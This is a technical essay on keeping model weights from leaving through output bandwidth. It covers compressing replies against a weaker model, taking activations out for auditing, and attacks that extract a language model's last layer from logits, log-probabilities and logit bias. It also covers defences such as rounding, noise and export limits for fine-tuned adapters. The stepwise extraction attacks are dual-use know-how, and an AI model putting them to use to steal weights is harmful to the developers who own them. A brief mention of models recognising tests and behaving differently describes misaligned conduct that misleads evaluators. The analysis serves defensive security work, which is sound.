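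The same commenter suggested 1 to 10 terabytes of output per data centre per day, and 1 to 10 terabytes for a model. This rough personal estimate assumes that Google has ten data centres and that its traffic grew 16-fold in eight months. Google's API traffic has grown more slowly, from 7 billion tokens a minute (PYMNTS, *Pichai Says Gemini App Has 650 Million Downloads*) to nearly 32 billion a year later (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). The newer rate is about 46 trillion tokens a day. If 10% of those tokens are output, Google's API would send out about 9 terabytes of text a day across all its models and sites.

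OpenRouter's traffic grew faster, reaching 137 trillion tokens a week in early September, about 20 times Rinberg's starting figure, according to EconoTimes' *Seven Crypto-Native AI Providers Processed 226 Billion Tokens a Day in October* (2026). Some of this growth may come from customers switching to OpenRouter from elsewhere, so multiplying OpenRouter's traffic by four no longer gives a reliable estimate for OpenAI.

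Model size seems to be growing more slowly than traffic. Musk has put Grok 5 at 6 trillion parameters, only twice the figure for Grok 4. If that is typical, an output cap that just covers demand protects the weights for less time each year. These estimates cover only text, and a service that generates images or video must send far more data per reply.

### Coding text against a weaker model

A developer can lower the cap without turning customers away by compressing replies before they cross the boundary. Greenblatt's design uses arithmetic coding, which represents a text as a range of numbers between 0 and 1. More predictable text gets a wider range, which takes fewer bits to identify. The predictions come from a weak model whose theft the developer could tolerate, with one copy inside the boundary and one outside.

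Suppose the strong model's reply is the three tokens "It is Paris". Given the same prompt, the weak model assigns these tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9.

1. "It" gets the first half of the line, from 0 to 0.5.
2. "is" gets the first 80% of that range, from 0 to 0.4.
3. "Paris" gets the first 90% of what is left, from 0 to 0.36.

The inner data centre sends the bits 00. Every binary fraction that begins with 00 lies between 0 and 0.25, which is inside the final range. The outer data centre runs its own copy of the weak model, works out the same ranges and reads off the three tokens. If both sides know the reply has three tokens, the inner data centre only has to send two bits instead of about 51.

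The number of bits needed to send a text is approximately the sum of −log₂ p over its tokens, where p is the probability the weak model assigned to each token. Here that is 1 + 0.32 + 0.15 = 1.47 bits, which the coder rounds up once for the whole message. A token with a probability of 0.001 would add about 10 bits.

The average amount of data sent out has two parts, one due to the strong model's randomness and the other to the weak model's wrong predictions. Greenblatt hoped to avoid most of the first part by having the outer data centre send in a random seed with each request. If the strong model is equally likely to write "large" or "big", ordinary coding uses one bit for the choice. With a shared seed, the weak model can make the same random choice, and the inner data centre sends bits only where the two models differ. Greenblatt was unsure which coding scheme would achieve this.

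The developer could also train the weak model to imitate the strong one, and train the strong one to write short replies that the weak one can easily predict. Greenblatt thought 100-fold compression was plausible but was "radically uncertain".

At such low rates, message headers can take up more space than the text. If the inner data centre sends ten tokens at a time for each of 128 requests, the text takes up 128 bits at 0.1 bits per token, while the standard internet headers on one message take up at least 320 bits. Redwood Research therefore assumes a purpose-built protocol with IDs of 8 or 16 bits for each batch.

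Some of the text a model generates doesn't have to cross the boundary. If a model writes ten drafts and picks the best, the other nine can stay inside, and so can its hidden reasoning. A model that reasons for 10,000 tokens before giving a 500-token answer needs to send out less than 5% of what it generates. Developers usually bill hidden reasoning as output, so a 10% output share may considerably overstate how much text has to leave.

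### How far text has shrunk in tests

In an early experiment for Redwood Research, Fabien Roger used Pythia, a family of open models in several sizes. Roger trained a large model on answers from Alpaca, a set of instructions with replies, then trained a smaller one to imitate its output. The small model could encode that output in less than 1 bit per token. Compression improved as both models grew, but reaching 0.1 bits per token seemed unlikely without further measures. Roger generated the output at temperature 0, so there was no randomness to encode.

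*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* tests compression on real conversations from LMSYS-Chat, a large collection of chats between users and language models. Mistral-7B, an open model, compressed the text to 0.18 of the size of the uncompressed tokens. Training an adapter for each of ten chat topics halved this ratio to 0.09, or about 1.4 bits per token. Choosing the adapter automatically from the user's prompt alone gave 0.10, although the selector picked the right topic only 55% of the time. Even the wrong adapters averaged 0.13, because all ten had learned what chat text looks like. On WildChat, another collection of user conversations, adapters matched to the topic reduced the ratio from 0.17 to 0.10.

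This method returns the exact text, but a customer usually needs only a good answer, so the team also asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to rewrite its solutions as succinctly as possible before compression. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, this reduced the ratio from 0.073 to 0.039, or to 0.034 when the team kept the most compressible of ten rewrites. The rewrites were about a quarter as long as the originals, but the ratio fell by only about half because the denser text was harder to predict.

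Picking the most compressible version changed accuracy by only a few percentage points compared with picking one at random. All the versions were written in the same way, so this comparison doesn't measure what a customer loses when a full explanation becomes a terse one. The team notes that the measure might penalise text that is long for a good reason, such as a teaching explanation.

Decompression is also fragile because both copies of the weak model must produce exactly the same probabilities. The rounding differences that complicate output checks can make the copies disagree, and one disagreement can garble everything after it. Using identical hardware and settings on both sides would help, as would restarting the compression at regular intervals so that an error spoils only one block. The team still considers the general problem unsolved.

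### Ten yes-or-no answers

The most extreme method in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* sends out only 10 bits per problem. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model outside the boundary, tries the problem and writes ten yes-or-no questions about its solution. Opus, inside the boundary, answers each with one bit, and Haiku revises its solution. By comparison, Opus's full reply to an AIME problem averages about 18,000 bits.

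Haiku's questions don't have to add to the outgoing data. If Opus's side can run Haiku and get identical results, it can generate the questions itself. Otherwise, Haiku can send them in over a one-way link, since the cap applies only to outgoing data.

The team tested this on problems that a stronger model had solved and Haiku had not. As a control, Haiku answered its own questions, which gave it the extra thinking time without any help from Opus. In a third version, Opus wrote the questions as well as the answers. The table gives the percentage of problems that Haiku then solved.

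| Test | Problems | Haiku asks and answers | Haiku asks, Opus answers | Opus asks and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 110 | 19.1 | 23.3 | 27.6 |
| MATH, algebra | 85 | 28.6 | 27.5 | 31.0 |
| MATH, geometry | 51 | 28.1 | 37.3 | 37.3 |
| MATH, number theory | 12 | 66.7 | 72.2 | 63.9 |
| GPQA (science, multiple choice) | 15 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 31.1 |
| AIME | 34 | 10.8 | 6.9 | 9.8 |
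| MBPP (programming) | 44 | 36.4 | 37.9 | 51.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 206 | 6.5 | 7.9 | 13.1 |

When Opus answered its questions, Haiku recovered 23% to 72% of the gap on the five easier tests and 7% to 38% on the three harder ones. But the 72% comes from only 12 problems. Haiku also did nearly as well on most tests when it answered its own questions. Some recoveries may be luck, because the team sorted the problems using a single attempt by each model.

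The team concludes that Opus's knowledge matters more on the harder tests. The table shows this clearly only on MBPP and Humanity's Last Exam, and only when Opus also writes the questions. Haiku cannot reproduce those questions outside the boundary, so they would have to be sent across as text, bringing the total far above 10 bits. Opus also had the correct solution when it answered, which it would not have on a real service.

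For problems with short answers, sending the answer itself would be better. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which fits in 10 bits, so Opus could have sent Haiku the answer to each of the 34 problems in the same number of bits. Asking questions makes more sense for long outputs such as programs, but there Haiku often asked about side issues such as input checks instead of its actual mistake. Allowing 100 questions instead of 10 brought only small and inconsistent gains.

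The team proposes trying the questions first, then a rewrite, and exact compression as a last resort. Replies for which the questions weren't enough would then account for nearly all the traffic. If ten answers were enough for 30% of replies and the rest went out at a ratio of 0.10, the average ratio would be 0.07, a saving of less than a third.

### The margin that is left

The table applies these rates to one popular model with 3 trillion parameters and an output of 625 billion tokens a day, which is a tenth of Neon's average API traffic. It assumes that the cap exactly equals average demand and that a thief takes over the whole link. The stolen copies use either 4 bits per parameter, which reduces quality only slightly, or half a bit, which seems a prudent figure for planning.

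| How replies leave | Bits per original token | Output per day | Time to steal 1.5 TB (4 bits) | Time to steal 188 GB (half a bit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed tokens | 16 | 1.25 TB | 1.2 days | 4 hours |
| Exact compression with adapters (ratio 0.10) | 1.6 | 125 GB | 12 days | 1.5 days |
| Short rewrites, compressed (ratio 0.035) | 0.56 | 44 GB | 34 days | 4 days |
| Greenblatt's hoped-for rate | 0.1 | 7.8 GB | 190 days | 24 days |
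| Ten bits for every 700-token reply | 0.014 | 1.1 GB | 3.7 years | 170 days |

Nobody has shown that the last two rows are achievable for a general service. With current methods, compression lengthens the time needed to steal the weights from hours to days, which gives a security team time to react but won't keep the weights safe for the life of the model. Spreading the traffic over ten sites would multiply these theft times by ten if the thief controlled only one site. A cap with room for busy periods would shorten the times.

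### Research that needs more than text

Research can need much more output than chat, because many studies use the model's activations, the intermediate values that it computes on the way to each token. Consider a model with 80 layers and 8,192 values per layer, the shape of Meta's Llama 3 70B. Saving one value of 16 bits for each position in every layer takes

80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.3 megabytes per token.

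The activations that a 70-billion-parameter model produces for one token take up about 1.3 megabytes, over 600,000 times as much as the token itself. A million tokens, roughly the text of ten short books, would produce 1.3 terabytes. The model's weights take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits, the same as the activations for about 107,000 tokens. A cap that lets researchers take activations out in bulk would therefore also let a thief take the weights.

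Activations can also reveal weights even when the server is working as designed. Someone who sees the inputs and outputs of one of the model's matrices gets a set of linear equations in its weights from each input-output pair. With 8,192 independent inputs, they can solve for a matrix with 8,192 columns, apart from rounding errors. Saving only the values between layers makes this harder, because each layer combines several matrices with non-linear steps.

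Outside auditors have been pressing for deeper access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release is too late, because some of the most severe risks may arise while the company is already using the model internally. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures and monitoring, which auditors cannot examine by prompting the model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which is known as evaluation awareness. Activations could help auditors detect this if they contain signs of recognition that are missing from the model's replies.

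Apollo Research, a safety organisation that tests models for deception, wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that frontier companies committed to something close to this in September 2026, covering training, evaluation and deployment. Apollo warns that the commitment may have little effect if evaluators don't get enough access or resources, or if companies give little weight to their findings.

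Evaluators can have deep access without a large output allowance if they work inside the boundary. Apollo proposes that they verify or refute specific safety claims by the developer and report publicly on the results. The report would be small even though the evidence behind it might fill terabytes. Redwood Research suggests subsidising heavy outside users who move their work next to the data centre.

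Google DeepMind has tried a limited version of this. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes tests in a cryptographically secure environment. The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and protected both the model's weights and the confidential test questions, according to *Google DeepMind Seals Gemini Test to Protect Benchmarks* (Abdullahi, 2026). Because a benchmark test needs only the model's answers and a score, the pilot doesn't establish that researchers could study a model's internals in the same way.

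How well analysis inside the protected system works depends on what researchers need to take out. RAND's example limit of 400 kilobytes an hour gives a sense of how long sending it out would take. The table uses the same 80-layer model.

| What leaves | Size | Time at 400 KB an hour |
|---|---|---|
| All activations for a million tokens | 1.3 TB | 374 years |
| One layer's activations for a million tokens | 16 GB | 4.7 years |
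| A sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features | 2.1 GB | 7 months |
| One layer's activations at the last token of 10,000 prompts | 164 MB | 17 days |
| A linear probe | 16 KB | 2.5 minutes |
| A thousand test scores | 4 KB | 36 seconds |

A linear probe is a classifier that tests for one property in the activations, such as whether the model treats a statement as true. It has one weight for each of the 8,192 values, so a researcher can train it inside on terabytes of data and take it out in minutes. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into thousands of separate features, is itself a large set of weights, so a researcher would have to leave it inside and take out only findings about particular features.

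Returning only summaries works best when researchers know beforehand what they want to measure. In exploratory work, though, they look at raw data, notice something odd and change the analysis. They can't easily do this from home, because a remote desktop running at 1 megabit per second sends out 450 megabytes an hour, more than 1,000 times RAND's example limit. They would have to travel to the site and be searched when they leave. Other scientists couldn't check the work without the same access, and an auditor would depend on the company under audit for computers and permission to run code.

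The developer also has to count a summary at its full size, because a researcher's program that runs next to the weights could write 16 kilobytes of them into a file labelled as a probe. An inspector might not notice, since a probe and a piece of a weight matrix are both lists of numbers.

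## What logits and probabilities reveal, and what rounding them achieves

Many users who want more than text need only the scores behind each token, not activations. These scores show how confident the model was and what else it might have written. But they come directly from the model's last layer, so an outside querier who collects enough of them can work out most of that layer, even when the server runs as designed.

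Interfaces usually return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the token probabilities, for only the few most likely tokens. The table gives ceilings on the number of bits returned per position for Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. Each token in a list of five takes about 17 bits to identify and 8 bits for its log-probability, so the list takes about 125 bits. The last column shows how many positions in the text an interface could report on each day under a cap of 274 megabytes a day, the example figure for protecting a two-terabyte model for two years.

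| Returned for each position | Ceiling (bits) | Positions per day |
|---|---|---|
| The sampled token | 17 | 129 million |
| Five tokens with 8-bit values | 125 | 18 million |
| Twenty tokens with 16-bit values | 659 | 3.3 million |
| All logits at 8 bits | 1.03 million | 2,136 |
| All logits at 16 bits | 2.05 million | 1,068 |

Returning full vectors at 16 bits would use up the day's budget on a page or two of text. Commercial interfaces instead return scores for a short list of tokens. According to *What do your logits know?* (2026), Google's Gemini and several OpenAI models expose scores for the top 20 tokens, while anyone who serves a model with vLLM can expose as many as they like.

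### How scores reveal weights

A language model's last layer is a matrix W with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The earlier layers turn the prompt into a list of h numbers, called the hidden vector, and the logits are W multiplied by that vector. The model's width, h, is much smaller than the vocabulary. LLaMA 65B, for example, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 8,192.

The table shows a toy model with four tokens and a width of 2, and the logits it gives for three prompts.

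| Token | Row of W | Hidden vector (3, 1) | Hidden vector (1, 2) | Hidden vector (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| C | (1, 1) | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| D | (2, −1) | 5 | 0 | 5 |

An outside querier sees only the logits. The third set of logits equals the first minus the second, and any further prompt would also give a linear combination of the first two. The querier can therefore tell that the model's hidden width is 2.

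The first two sets of logits, side by side, also give most of W. In W, row C is the sum of rows A and B, and row D is twice row A minus row B. The logits are related in the same way, since (4, 3) is (3, 1) plus (1, 2), and (5, 0) is twice (3, 1) minus (1, 2). The querier lacks only the model's coordinates, so it has (3, 1) for token A where the model has (1, 0). In general, the querier obtains W × G, where G is an unknown h by h matrix. More queries cannot fully determine G, because a model with a different last layer and matching changes to its earlier layers can give the same logits.

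Real logits contain rounding errors, so a new set is never an exact mixture of the old ones. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) instead measured how much the logits vary in each independent direction. The variation drops sharply after h directions, where h is the model's width. This method found the width to within one or two for five of the six open models tested. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768, because the model uses only 757 directions at its normal precision.

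Log-probabilities contain slightly less information than logits. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so log-probabilities show only the differences between logits. The querier loses one number per prompt, which does little to hinder the attack.

### What researchers extracted from commercial models

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) had reported the same weakness in much simpler models. A logistic regression multiplies d input values by d weights, adds a constant and converts the total into a probability. Each exact probability gives one linear equation in the d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 probabilities are enough to solve for all of them. The team trained a digit classifier on Amazon's service, then copied it through the public interface with 650 queries, in 70 seconds and for seven cents. The copy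 agreed with the original on every input they tested.

In March 2024, two teams applied linear algebra to commercial language models. OpenAI's interface returned only five log-probabilities at a time, but its logit bias setting let users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues used it to bring other tokens into the top five, and so learned four new logits per query. OpenAI had given them permission and confirmed the model widths they found.

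| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The second team, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), collected nearly 6,000 full outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo for *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. The variation dropped after 4,600 to 4,650 directions. They still estimated the model's width at 4,096, because widths are usually powers of two and faulty outputs would push the measurement up. The first reason is weak, since babbage-002 has a width of 1,536, which is not a power of two.

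The last layer is a small part of a large model. In LLaMA 65B it has about 262 million parameters, or 0.4% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the layer before it, because the attack's simple equations don't hold across non-linear steps. They also saw no immediate practical consequences of the last layer being stolen. It is useful to a competitor mainly because its width gives a rough idea of the model's size.

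### How the attacks fit the counting rule

If ada uses GPT-2's vocabulary, its last layer is a matrix of 50,257 by 1,024 numbers. At 16 bits per number, that is 823 million bits, or 103 megabytes. By the counting rule, a thief who can predict none of those bits needs at least 103 megabytes of answers. A full logit vector at 16 bits per logit carries at most 804,112 bits, so the thief needs at least 1,024 vectors, the same number that linear algebra requires. With one sampled token per answer, the minimum is about 53 million answers.

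At the real attack's rate of four logits per query, extracting all 51 million takes about 13 million queries. If each log-probability is a 32-bit number, those answers carry at most about 380 megabytes, nearly four times the minimum the rule requires. A thief who accepts a less precise copy, as in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, needs less data, and at 4 bits per number the minimum falls to 26 megabytes.

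Users who see no log-probabilities can still measure logits if they can shift them, by finding how much bias a token needs before the model picks it. The best such method Carlini and colleagues found took 3.7 queries per logit, about 15 times as many as with log-probabilities. Because users could shift at most 300 tokens at once, Carlini and colleagues used the counting rule to calculate that each answer carried at most log₂ 300 ≈ 8.2 bits. A method as precise as theirs would therefore need at least 3.0 queries per logit.

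The attack therefore used about 80% of the ceiling. The calculation assumes that a logit is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of 100, but real logits cluster, so the true minimum is probably lower. Even so, this attack is much closer to binary search than to password guessing. An operator who offers logit bias should not assume that an outside querier can use only a tiny part of each answer.

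By the same rule, one of the published cost estimates is too low. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that the simplest token-only method needs 800,000 calls to recover a full output of 100,000 logits at a precision of one part in 100 million, or eight calls per logit. Each call answers one yes-or-no question, so eight calls can distinguish only 256 values, and that precision takes about 27. The correction raises their price for mapping gpt-3.5-turbo's outputs from $16,384 to about $54,000. They seem to have used a base-10 logarithm where the method requires base 2.

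### What changed after the attacks

Carlini and colleagues notified the affected companies in December 2023. Google changed its interface after the standard 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. According to the team's blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), both companies limited queries that combine logit bias with log-probabilities. At OpenAI, the bias no longer affects the log-probabilities that users see, which makes the attack considerably more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic's models were not vulnerable because its interface had never offered logit bias.

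Papers differ on which providers still return log-probabilities. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) describes OpenAI as the only major commercial provider that does, and only for a handful of models through workarounds. But *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) includes log-probabilities recorded that year from xAI's Grok 4 and from models hosted by Azure, Fireworks and several other companies. The first paper may use a stricter standard, because its method needs far more values than a short list of log-probabilities contains.

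Its method identifies a model from its outputs. In most language models, a normalisation step just before the last layer places all hidden vectors on a sphere, and W stretches that sphere into an ellipsoid. Each model has its own ellipsoid, so an output that lies on it very probably came from that model. Carlini and colleagues had already used the ellipsoid to determine the unknown matrix G up to a rotation, which removes about half of its unknowns, but they tested this only on a model with 14 million parameters. For a model of width 4,096, it would take about 8.4 million full outputs, and the computing time can grow with the sixth power of the width.

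Logit bias can also reveal the actual values of logits, not just the differences between them. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) shows how to recover these values from the chosen tokens alone. Suppose two tokens have logits of 30 and 28 in one model, and 29.875 and 27.875 in another, so their probabilities are the same in both. Adding biases of 2 and 4 brings both tokens to 32 in the first model and 31.875 in the second. Computers store numbers just below 32 twice as finely as numbers just above it, so a tiny extra bias on the second token can be lost to rounding in the first model but survive in the second. The two models can then choose different tokens.

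Chen and Gong's method recovers a pair of logits exactly in at most 52 queries. Two queries select the tokens, and the other 50 give yes-or-no answers, which carry at most 50 bits. The two logits and the rule for breaking ties amount to about 47 bits, so the method wastes few queries. It worked on all 128 test inputs for Qwen3-0.6B in each of three serving programs. In a separate experiment, Chen and Gong extracted the complete last layer of a small model (512 by 64 numbers), up to the unknown matrix G, without seeing any probabilities.

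The proofs assume that the logits stay exactly the same from one query to the next, which may not hold on a busy server. The server can also close the leak easily by subtracting the largest logit from all the others before it adds the bias, which makes the two models in the example identical. In controlled tests, this removed every difference that Chen and Gong could observe, and the model still chose the same tokens.

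### Shorter lists

How much a top-20 list hides about the rest of the vocabulary depends on whether it gives logits or log-probabilities. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, studied a small Qwen3 model that they had trained on mathematics. If an interface returns 20 raw logits, the hidden tokens could together have up to 91% of the probability on average, with the maximum reached when every hidden token is as likely as the twentieth. If it returns log-probabilities, the user can add up the 20 probabilities and see exactly how much is missing, which averaged 17.6%.

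These figures are for a single answer, and a user who can shift tokens' scores can make hidden tokens appear in the output. Carlini and colleagues showed that even a very restrictive interface leaks logits to such a user. It returned only the top token's log-probability and allowed only a bias of −1. Lowering another token's score raises the top token's probability slightly, and the user can calculate the other token's score from the size of the rise. This method is less precise than the top-5 attack and takes four times as many queries.

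Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs without logit bias, but that doesn't prove there isn't one. A row of W contains h unknown numbers, and each appearance of its token in a list supplies at most one equation. For a model of width 4,096, a token would have to appear in at least 4,096 lists to determine its row. A common word could appear that often quickly, but a rare symbol might never reach the top 20. The querier would have to work out the hidden vectors at the same time.

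Short lists of top-K scores protect a model's last layer better than its abilities. In experiments by Nie and colleagues, a student trained on top-K scores gained only 12% of the teacher's added skill in mathematics, while a student trained on ordinary generated text gained 96%.

### Rounding

Output quantization rounds the returned numbers so that each can take fewer values. Tramèr and colleagues tested it on the small models they had copied. For models that sort inputs into several categories, rounding the probabilities to four or five decimals had no effect on the attack. Rounding to two or three decimals made the copies less accurate, but they were still far more accurate than copies built from category labels alone.

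Rounding worked better for some decision trees, because the attack used exact confidence scores to tell the ends of the branches apart. Rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened the attack on most classification trees, although it still worked fully on two of them at three decimals. *ES Attack* (2020) found that rounding to two decimals did not affect any of the attacks it tested on image classifiers. Even when the target reported only 0 or 1 for each category, the copies were usually more than 80% accurate.

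These experiments measured whether a copy gave the same classifications, which it can do with slightly wrong weights, so they don't show how rounding log-probabilities would affect the extraction of a language model's last layer. Carlini and colleagues ran a more relevant test when they rounded the weights of Llama-7B to 8 and 4 bits and found its width, h, just as easily. But logits computed from rounded weights still lie in an h-dimensional space, and rounding the logits themselves would move them slightly out of it.

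A user who can shift scores before they are rounded can recover the lost precision. Suppose an interface rounds to whole numbers and the true score is 2.37. The interface returns 2, so the score lies between 1.5 and 2.5. If the user adds 0.5, the answer becomes 3, so the score is at least 2. Adding 0.25 instead also gives 3, which raises the lower limit to 2.25. Adding 0.125 gives 2, so the score is below 2.375. These three extra answers reduce the width of the range from 1 to 0.125.

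Each of those answers supplied one bit. If the interface returns 8-bit values and the developer counts each as a full 8 bits, the user gains one bit for every 8 bits of budget used. Rounding therefore makes a thief using this method exhaust the budget faster.

Repeating the same query reveals nothing new, because the same number always rounds the same way. But rounding errors differ between prompts, and they partly cancel when someone fits a single matrix to all the answers. Carlini and colleagues note that using more prompts than the minimum improves precision.

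Rounding reduces how much information one answer can carry, but not the total a thief needs. Stealing the 50,257 by 1,024 matrix takes at least 1,024 full vectors at 16 bits per value or 2,048 at 8 bits, which is 103 megabytes either way. The developer benefits because honest users can make twice as many calls at 8 bits within the same output budget. The gain is smaller for short lists because identifying the tokens takes 85 of the 125 bits in a top-5 list. Cutting the values from 8 bits to 4 lowers the ceiling only to 105 bits.

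### Noise

A developer can also add random noise to the logits. Carlini and colleagues found that more noise led to larger errors in the extracted matrix, but it makes the logits less useful to everyone else. They kept the noise the same for repeated prompts, because a user can average out fresh noise. Averaging 100 answers makes fresh noise ten times smaller, which gains about 3.3 bits of precision per value but uses 100 times as much of the budget.

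OpenAI's interface already had some accidental noise. Finlayson and colleagues found that it gave several slightly different answers to the same query, perhaps because copies of the model ran on different hardware. They could tell the versions apart by the gap between the two most likely tokens. They estimated that having four versions raised the cost of mapping the outputs from $512 to $2,724.

A provider can also disguise the model's width. Carlini and colleagues added small random components to GPT-2 Small's outputs so that it appeared to have a width of 1,024 instead of 768. This misleads a competitor about the model's size with little effect on its answers.

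Rounding lowers the maximum amount of information each output can carry, so its benefit doesn't depend on what the attacker can do. Adding noise doesn't lower that maximum, because a noisy 16-bit number can still take 65,536 values.

### Removing the controls

Removing logit bias would stop every extraction method that Carlini's and Finlayson's teams describe. But developers use logit bias to keep a model's output in a required format, block unwanted words, and imitate the effects of fine-tuning. Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, which would preserve some of these uses.

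A list of blocked tokens is safe only if the interface calculates its log-probabilities before it applies the block. Otherwise, blocking a token with a probability of 0.2 would raise another token's probability from 0.4 to 0.5, and users could work out the 0.2 from that rise. They could then measure the probabilities of hidden tokens one at a time, much as they can with a bias of −1.

Carlini and colleagues also warn that other settings, such as an unrestricted temperature, could leak logits over a series of queries. Removing one setting therefore doesn't guarantee that the remaining answers carry no information about the weights. The ceiling covers attacks not yet discovered, but only if the developer applies it everywhere that scores appear, including log-probabilities returned during training.

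### What honest users need

Most evaluations need much less than full vectors. Checking calibration, for example, means testing whether answers assigned a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. Two decimal places are enough for this, but not for studying rare behaviour, because a dangerous answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would be rounded to 0.00.

Rounding the log-probability instead of the probability avoids this problem. With 8 bits and steps of 0.1, the values run from 0 to −25.5 and cover probabilities down to about 1 in 100 billion, with an error of around 5%. Adding noise would be worse for both purposes, especially if repeating a prompt always gives the same noise, because the researcher could not average it out.

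In a multiple-choice test, the evaluator needs only the scores for the letters A to D. At 8 bits each, these take 32 bits, about a quarter of a top-5 list, because the reply doesn't have to name the tokens. But if users could request any four tokens, they could read the whole vocabulary four logits at a time, without logit bias. A fixed menu of, say, 100 tokens for letters, digits and common answers would expose at most those 100 rows of W. It also couldn't reveal the width of a model wider than 100, because 100 logits can vary in only 100 directions.

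Customers also use log-probabilities to check that they are getting the model they pay for. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* detected three changes to one model hosted by Nebius between August and October 2025, and one change to Grok 4 between July and October. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines how customers can tell whether a provider has substituted a different model. A menu of 100 tokens might be enough to detect a change.

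Finlayson and colleagues also want to identify the kind of change. If the logits change but still fit into the same h-dimensional space, the provider has probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained only the earlier layers. If the space changes, the last layer is different. They think this accountability matters more than keeping the last layer secret, and that providers may prefer to leave the access open. The audit would use much of a strict output budget, because it requires the same full outputs that reveal the last layer.

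## Training calls and saved adapters as a way out for weights

Researchers who fine-tune a protected model through an interface get scores back from it, and many also want to download the trained adapter. A single large adapter file could carry as much information as hundreds of millions of sampled tokens, so a handful of downloads could use up the model's whole output budget.

### What training services return

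Tinker is a fine-tuning service from Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company. Customers can train LoRA adapters for open-weight models with one billion to more than a trillion parameters and download the trained adapters, according to the company's overview page, *Tinker*. The service launched with 14 models and had added more than 20 by October 2026, according to the company's *One Year of Tinker* (2026).

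The customer's own program holds the training data and decides what to do at each step, while Tinker's servers do the heavy computing. The servers calculate the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the training text, and the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if any one trainable number rose slightly. Another call uses the gradient to update the adapter. The table, based mainly on Thinking Machines Lab's *API Reference*, shows what the customer gets back. Its ceilings assume 17 bits per token and 32 bits per score.

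| Call | What the customer receives | Approximate ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Sample text | Tokens and, on request, their log-probabilities | 49 bits per token |
| Score a prompt | A log-probability for every token in it | 32 bits per token |
| Compute gradients | Outputs of the loss function and training metrics | 32 bits per training token, with one score each |
| Update the adapter | Metrics | A few numbers |
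| Save a checkpoint on the server | The checkpoint's path | A short piece of text |
| Download the adapter | A file of weights and its settings | 828 MB at rank 32 on a 70-billion-parameter model |

The adapter is usually by far the largest item. The scores from training would total 828 megabytes only after about 207 million training tokens.

Returning the gradients themselves would send out much more data. A gradient has one number for every number in the adapter, so each training step would send out as much data as an export. Tinker's documentation is inconsistent about whether the service returns gradients. Thinking Machines Lab's *TrainingClient* lists them among the results of the gradient call. But the reference page has no field for them, and the overview describes the servers as accumulating them, so they probably stay on the server.

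If the base model is closed, the scores reveal more than their size suggests. The customer writes the text, so they can get the log-probability of any token after any text. They could measure the whole vocabulary without the logit bias that the 2024 attacks on OpenAI's models relied on. For a model with a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and a width of 8,192, recovering the last layer would take about 1.05 billion scores, or 4.2 gigabytes. A company that offers training on a closed model therefore has to round and limit these scores as carefully as those from its text interface.

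Most of Tinker's base models are public, so downloading an adapter for one of them cannot leak a secret base. With closed models, the adapter usually stays on the server, and the customer uses the tuned model through the interface. *ModeLeak*, a study of Google's Vertex AI by the security company Palo Alto Networks, has a screenshot of the export button greyed out for a tuned language model, although customers could export other kinds of model.

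Tinker briefly worked this way for one model. On November 5, 2026, Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced a 594-billion-parameter model that customers could fine-tune and sample from but not download. They also could not download their own checkpoints of it until the company released the base weights, which it planned to do the following week, after outside safety tests. The company's *What's new* page later confirmed the release.

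The company was following Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (July 2026), a plan that mainly addresses misuse and suggests hosted fine-tuning as a possible stage before full release. Customers lost little when the company held back the adapters, because nobody outside the company could have run one without the base model.

### How large an adapter is

For a frozen matrix W with n inputs and m outputs, the two thin LoRA matrices are B (m by r) and A (r by n), where r is the rank. Together they have r × (n + m) parameters, compared with n × m in W.

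A model with the shape of Meta's Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, each with seven such matrices.

| Matrices in each layer | Inputs plus outputs |
|---|---|
| Query and output (attention) | 2 × (8,192 + 8,192) = 32,768 |
| Key and value (attention) | 2 × (8,192 + 1,024) = 18,432 |
| Three feed-forward matrices | 3 × (8,192 + 28,672) = 110,592 |
| Total | 161,792 |

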